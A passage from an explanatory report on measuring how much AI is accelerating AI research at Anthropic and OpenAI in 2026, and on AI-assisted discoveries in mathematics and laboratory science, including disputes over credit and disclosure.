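The main evidence of how much AI helps the companies that build it comes from their own records. Trials with outside volunteers can't show this, because company staff often use new models before anyone else does. Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed figures in 2026, and both have reasons to care how those figures look, since high numbers may impress investors and low ones may reassure regulators. Comparable figures for Google DeepMind and for Chinese AI companies are hard to find. Toner and colleagues observe that public data on the subject depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

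### Code and staff polls at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote, which the company reports was more than 80% in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, in a securities filing, had put the share above 90% for September.

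Anthropic calculated the May figure by dividing the merged lines it traced to Claude by all merged lines. The result probably understates Claude's contribution, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines were written by other programs, not people. It also leaves out scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more with that code included. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do.

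Code per engineer has risen too. It stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. According to Infobae, the filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the two figures measure different things.

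Anthropic has some evidence that the quality of Claude's coding work has improved. A Claude model judges whether each Claude Code session succeeded without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree.

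Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would not have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the company gained the value of the fixes rather than saving four years of labour.

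In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to their output without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

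Other staff estimates rise steeply, but they come from different groups answering different questions, so they don't form a reliable trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites a median of 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by November staff were informally reporting about 12 with Anthropic's internal models. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, was weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

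### How Anthropic built its automation index

The R&D Automation Index is Anthropic's attempt to measure how much of its research, including work that produces no code, is done by AI. Anthropic published it in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also released its methods so that other laboratories could measure the same things.

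IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own model development. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model development tasks. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

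By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at the level Anthropic calls "collaborates" or higher. None of the work was at AL5, where AI works with little or no human involvement.

An index that counts tasks above a cut-off can rise faster than the underlying ability. Suppose a rater says that AI leads a task once it does 75% of the steps. If Claude went from doing 70% of the steps to 80% on many tasks at about the same time, all of those tasks would start to count and the index would jump. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much.

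The ratings also depend on which model gives them. Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges can apply very different standards. A judge might rate a model from its own family too high or too low. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the index and its other measurements.

### Agent-workdays and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) mostly measures activity. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, totalled across all the researchers' agents, including those started by other agents. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

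At that ratio, ten researchers working an eight-hour day would have agents running for a total of 248 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this measures running time, not output. An agent might spend three hours on a dead end, or finish in ten minutes what would take a person a day, so the ratio could overstate or understate what agents contribute.

The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices the company charges outside customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. At $600 a day, the total over 250 working days is $150,000. OpenAI's own costs may be lower than its prices. Its definition of "researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including project managers.

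In August 2026, the number of experiments per person running them at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. Researchers also ask colleagues for technical help less often. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This decline is modest evidence, but it's harder to inflate than a count of lines of code or hours, because researchers whose experiments are still broken have good reason to ask for help.

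OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI defined by how long a person would need to do the task. The comparison covers only tasks whose outcome the system could determine. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

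OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found growth in every category, especially technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the output. This matches Anthropic's account, in which people still choose most of the goals.

OpenAI says these measurements show that it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can handle clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and lets people choose the task and correct the work. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It cautions that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as the individual measures suggest.

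### More code than people can review

Anthropic has already found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code, which is the kind of limit Amdahl's law predicts. If a team can check 100 changes a week, it can safely adopt only 100, even if Claude writes 800. The company also has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Claude now does some of the reviewing at Anthropic, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. Anthropic ran this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. The check makes human reviewers' work easier, but it would have missed the rest of those bugs.

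Kwa (2026), one of the METR researchers who introduced the time horizon, estimates how much more research an eightfold rise in code could support. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI speeds up only the coding. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The answer hardly changes with σ. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets easier, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. That would free most of their coding time for other things. When code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much. The table gives Kwa's results and those from applying the same equations to the later figure of 45 times as much code.

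| σ between code and other work | Coding speed-up, at 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding, at 8 times the code | Research output, at 8 times the code | Research output, at 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times | 12 times |

The estimates agree at 8 times as much code only by mathematical coincidence. At 45 times as much, they differ by more than a factor of three, so the newer figure is much harder to interpret without knowing how researchers divide their time.

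All these results depend on the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI, which Kwa gives reasons to doubt. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people may ask it for things they barely need, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code grew longer in the same way, and AI helped less with important code than with trivial code, the eightfold rise would mean only 1.8 to 2.1 times as much research. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with it.

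### How much uplift would double the pace

Even if researchers got four times as much done, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because it also depends on compute. Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disagree about how large the difference is. In the document it published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the productivity uplift its staff got from AI would have to be about ten times as large to double the overall pace of progress. The observed uplift was fourfold, so it would have to be about 40-fold.

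Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, puts the requirement at only about 5. Greenblatt takes an uplift of 4 to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. If L is that speed-up and C is the increase in compute for experiments, AI R&D becomes

L^0.55 × C^0.45

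times as fast. With L = 4 and no extra compute, the result is about 2.1. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to this research and the other third to larger training runs, which don't speed up. Overall progress therefore becomes about 1.8 times as fast (2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3).

The exponent on labour, 0.55, is the weight of labour in research, but Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The next table shows how much the results depend on this exponent.

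| Weight of labour | Pace of AI progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 39 times |

Anthropic's factor of about 40 corresponds to a weight of 0.25 in this formula, just outside Greenblatt's range. Anthropic and Greenblatt may therefore disagree partly over how much research depends on experiments, the question on which Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. Greenblatt could not check this because Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate.

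The two sides may also mean different things by uplift. Staff who report how much faster they do their current work may be counting tasks that are worth doing only because AI makes them quick, so the speedup they report can exceed the gain in value, as it did in METR's survey. Hiring four times as many employees would help less than making the existing ones four times as fast, because a larger staff needs more coordination.

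Greenblatt's own estimate of the uplift from Mythos Preview, in the sense the formula uses, was about 1.55. That would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. So Greenblatt thinks Anthropic overstated how much AI was helping but understated how much such help would speed up progress.

### Whether AI models are improving faster

If AI is speeding up research, AI models should be improving faster than before. METR (2026) warns that this evidence always comes late, because researchers can see an acceleration only after it has produced a better model. They then have to separate AI's contribution from the contributions of people and compute.

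Some of the speed-up in AI progress came too early for AI to have caused much of it. Todd notes that METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, began rising faster in 2024. At that time, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

The evidence from spring 2026 was ambiguous. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's version put it roughly on trend. Todd thought the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been catching up after earlier models scored below the trend. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model and a one-time increase in training compute. Todd found these explanations more plausible than research automation, because the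 AI models available during Mythos Preview's development had not helped Anthropic's researchers enough. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research but kept the details confidential.

The best evidence for a later acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

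METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from Anthropic's version of the index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to these tests than other companies' models.

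METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute, although factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

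Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. The assessment is still more credible than a company's account of itself, because METR reached its own conclusions and disclosed where the missing evidence mattered.

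Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the labour uplift implied by METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If AI doubles the overall pace while compute grows as before, software must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour uplift must be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates today's uplift at 10, close to the 12 that some staff report.

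The required uplift is smaller if AI caused only part of the acceleration. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone sped progress up by a factor of about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires an uplift of 3.8. With the 1.4 estimate in place of 1.9, the required uplift is only about 2. Both figures leave out the extra uplift needed as ideas get harder to find, but they show how much Cotra's figure of 10 depends on METR's central estimate.

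Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR saw, the company added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Given the uncertainty, "about 2" would have been a fairer summary than "less than 2". The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

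OpenAI and Anthropic have since published another measure of progress, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss doesn't depend on the later stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and write code. It therefore doesn't reflect improvements that agents make to that stage.

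### What better records could settle

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes measures of both the extent of automation and its effects. One is how researchers divide their time. Kwa's calculation shows why this would help. If Anthropic's researchers spent 17% of their time coding while producing eight times as much code, σ would be about 0.5, but if they spent 83%, it would be about 2. Knowing σ would make it possible to infer much more about research as a whole from the figure for code.

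Another proposed measure is capital's share of AI R&D spending, the part that goes on things such as chips rather than pay. A rising share could be a sign that companies are replacing researchers' work with AI. But it could also rise because training runs are getting larger, so companies would need to report separately what they spend on running agents, on experiments and on training. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety research.

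In a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner and colleagues say existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI R&D. They recommend collecting current indicators more systematically, developing new ones and designing disclosure rules that make them public.

To improve staff surveys, Redwood Research wants companies to publish the exact question and say how long people spent answering it. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a random sample, and would prefer an outside organisation to interview them. The answers could change forecasts. When Greenblatt wrote, his median estimate was that AI would match people's contribution to AI R&D in five years. If he had believed that Anthropic's uplift was really 4, he would have cut that to about two and a half years.

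## Discoveries made with AI

A single discovery can show that AI systems can do work that people had failed to do for decades, but not how much faster research has become. By the end of 2026, there were many such discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science but only a few in laboratory science.

In mathematics, AI moved quickly from finding existing answers to producing a new result. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) explained in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had only found answers that were already on the internet. OpenAI later produced a new result on another Erdős question, which asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements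 based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI reports that a general-purpose model found an infinite family of better ones. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

### Infinite speeds in an ideal fluid

The best-documented case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to design aircraft and meteorologists use to forecast the weather. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

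∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A solver could prove either that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, or that a flow can break down, with or without a smooth outside force.

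On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid flow can break down. The proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force that produces a vortex. The vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the speed becomes infinite while the total energy stays finite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. On 1 September, its staff set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to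 Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million at that price. This is consistent with the figure of "several million dollars" from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has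 Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The proof also drew heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had not used AI. Most specialists looked for blowups with computer simulations, but these two had built them by hand. Terence Tao (2026), also a mathematician, explains that their method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow. The larger motion amplifies each new set of ripples until it dominates the flow, by which time the next set is due. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blowup in the Euler equations, but combining infinitely many layers of ripples made the outside force too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

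Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced that they had done this for the Euler equations. They had worked in their own time with AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and progress was slow for most of the year until a breakthrough in August. Lean confirmed the proof on 22 August, though Buckmaster called the AI's first version "the most horrendous I have ever read". In November they and a colleague, Matei Coiculescu, published blowups that need no outside force.

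| Announced | Equations | Who found the blowup | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Euler | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | Smooth |
| 8 September | Euler | OpenAI's agents | None |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's agents | Smooth |
| 20 November | Euler | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI | None |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | None |

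The November proof for Navier–Stokes uses a different method, which Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Specialists had expected that this might work, so here too AI completed a plan that people already had.

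### The dispute over credit

OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster had entered the pair's drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on them. He says he got no answer, doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data, and is not accusing anyone.

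OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to find the Euler blowup with a smooth force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication, and that its own proofs differ significantly from theirs. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all allegations about the proof's origins.

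Buckmaster was suspicious partly because OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force, an approach he thought almost nobody else was taking. That is weak evidence of a leak, since OpenAI had assigned agents to every version of the problem and their Euler blowup used no outside force. But the rumour alone was valuable, because anyone deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a 90-year-old problem would want to know that somebody had just solved it with AI.

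Outsiders can't settle the dispute over credit without examining OpenAI's training data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work when those companies compete with them for discoveries.

### 4,000 problems and 722 manuscripts

Navier–Stokes was a single problem with a huge budget, so OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, is better evidence of what the same model could do routinely. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI disclosed it had given the model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT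 Pro, the company's most expensive public service at the time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000.

The model made progress on 372 problems, or 9% of those it tried. By OpenAI's count, it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems, and solved special cases of another 27%. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro counting the failures, instead of three, which is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

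Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues add that another 14 papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at this level. About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the rest could have problems.

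The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about problems such as choosing one of 100 hat colours for each person in a large group, subject to rules. Each rule links two people, so that whatever colour Ann wears, exactly one colour is right for Bob. If some choice of hats satisfies every rule, it is easy to find one by picking a colour for Ann, following the rules from person to person, and trying her next colour if that fails. But if the best choice breaks even 1% of the rules, this method fails, because each broken rule leads to wrong colours for everyone after it. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell cases where people can satisfy nearly all the rules from cases where they can satisfy almost none. This means that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands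 of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

The conjecture matters because many other results depended on it. One concerns how to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always finds a division with at least 87.8% as many links between the groups as the best one. Computer scientists had shown that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard if Khot was right, so they now know they can stop looking for a general improvement.

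*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof among 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. The proof comes with a Lean version. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. If she is right, the model did more than complete someone else's plan.

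Other records still depend on older human ideas. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, Quanta Magazine reported in November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more record curves can't settle the question.

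### Why mathematics moved first

AI can make many mistakes and still be very useful if they are easy to catch. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate solution at negligible cost as soon as an AI system produces it, so the system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biology, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

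Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 ideas and ten of them are right. If they are proofs written in Lean, a computer can discard the 990 wrong ones in an afternoon. If they are drug candidates, the laboratory test might detect 80% of the drugs that work but give a positive result for 5% of those that don't. Testing all 1,000 would then produce about 8 true positives and about 50 false ones. The laboratory would have to repeat the tests or design better ones to tell them apart, and it still wouldn't know whether the drugs work in patients.

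People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, because Lean would accept a perfect proof of a slightly different statement. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the formal proofs in it. A proof can also be checked before people understand it. On 20 November, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was enormous and existed only in Lean. Tao ranked that day's three results by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. Mathematicians still had to verify it and work out the argument from the code.

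### Discoveries in the laboratory

Computers can search for candidates as quickly in biology as in mathematics, but biologists must then run experiments to learn what the candidates do. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

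CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *The New York Times*, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. As with Navier–Stokes, two groups reached similar results at about the same time, and one of them had shown its work to a product made by the other.

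An earlier test deliberately used unpublished work. In 2025, Google asked its AI co-scientist, a system of agents that proposes hypotheses, how certain pieces of virus-like DNA spread among many species of bacteria. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had already answered this question in experiments. After two days, the explanation the system ranked first was the correct one, that the DNA takes tails from different viruses. The team had not published this answer, but it had given the system its 2023 paper showing that such DNA takes tails from viruses, so the system supplied only the last step of the argument.

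Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After searching the literature, Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells, Robin analysed the data, and a second round of tests identified ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin did most of the thinking but relied on people for all the physical work. The result comes from cells in a dish, so only a clinical trial could show whether ripasudil helps patients.

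Robotic laboratories automate the physical work as well. Adam, the robot scientist of 2009, tested hypotheses about yeast genes. In October 2026, Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* reported on a new system that goes from hypothesis to interpretation with minimal human input. The best-known robotic laboratory in materials science is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. AI software suggested recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray measurements. In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as new.

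Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds with their atoms arranged less regularly than the software had assumed. The robots had worked quickly and with little supervision, but the automatic check could not reliably tell new materials from known ones, so people still had to examine the lab's claims.

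### Failures, steering and the choice of problem

Readers can't tell from a list of discoveries how often AI succeeds unless the list includes the failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solutions and reported that the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried. The pseudonymous mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the number was about 500. If that is right, and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solution actually cost 50 times the published figure. This is why OpenAI's disclosure in October of the 4,000 problems was useful. There is no comparable number for biology, where researchers rarely announce that a hypothesis has failed in the laboratory.

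It is also hard to find out how much people steered the AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI at first told the pair that its Navier–Stokes proof had needed "very little human input". According to OpenAI's later account, staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed ideas from group to group. This help might have decided whether the attempt succeeded, even though it doesn't amount to writing the proof. Small interventions matter too. When Anthropic used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens, its prompts included a reminder that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", according to Willison.

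An advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. In October, OpenAI gave prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused, saying such tests help it develop better tools for science.

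Most of these successes began with a question that people had already stated precisely and judged important. Mathematicians value such questions partly for the theories they develop while trying to answer them. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of their research. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had described how this could happen in a series of posts, which eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises. In his scenario, a company with enormous computing power could solve Navier–Stokes in private and reveal so little of the process that mathematics would gain almost nothing.

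AI may be starting to contribute to theory as well. In December 2026, Alpöge announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory, and wrote that the key was finding "the right definition". Choosing definitions is a large part of building a mathematical theory, so this would be a more creative contribution than proving a stated conjecture. But Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, could not find the definition in the announcement. Woit thinks pure mathematics has already reached its "singularity", and that for now this mostly means vast amounts of Lean code that people can't read.

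## Effects on science as a whole

If AI were making scientists in general much more productive, the gains should eventually appear in statistics about science as well as in a list of discoveries. The number of papers is already rising quickly, but it is a poor measure of how much people have learned.

### How many scientists use AI

Surveys give very different figures for AI use, largely because their questions differ. Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers* (2025) reports that 84% of 2,430 researchers used AI in August 2025. *Elsevier reports*, from Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, gives a figure of about 58% from a survey of 3,200 researchers in the same year.

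Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports a larger survey, from March 2026, in which nearly half of 10,480 researchers said they often used AI to gather information and edit text. The share was about 48% among people with less than three years' experience and 34% among those with at least 20 years. People who like AI may be more willing to answer such surveys, so all these figures could be too high.

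Using AI to search the literature or polish text is far from automating research. Agents that write and run code come closer, and scientists adopted them later. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) cites an early 2026 survey in which 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents. Use had begun to surge only in late December 2025.

Counts of published papers give lower figures than surveys do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than the year before. They made up 6.8% of all papers in those fields, up from less than 1% in 2010. The 2025 share ranged from 5.8% in the physical sciences to 8.8% in Earth science. The count would include a paper that uses a neural network to classify satellite images, but not one whose author only used a chatbot to edit the introduction.

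Scientists rarely disclose that they used AI to write their papers. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), researchers at Peking University looked at more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed using AI writing tools. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) instead used changes in word frequencies to estimate that, by September 2024, language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of papers in mathematics and the Nature journals.

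### More papers on a narrower range of topics

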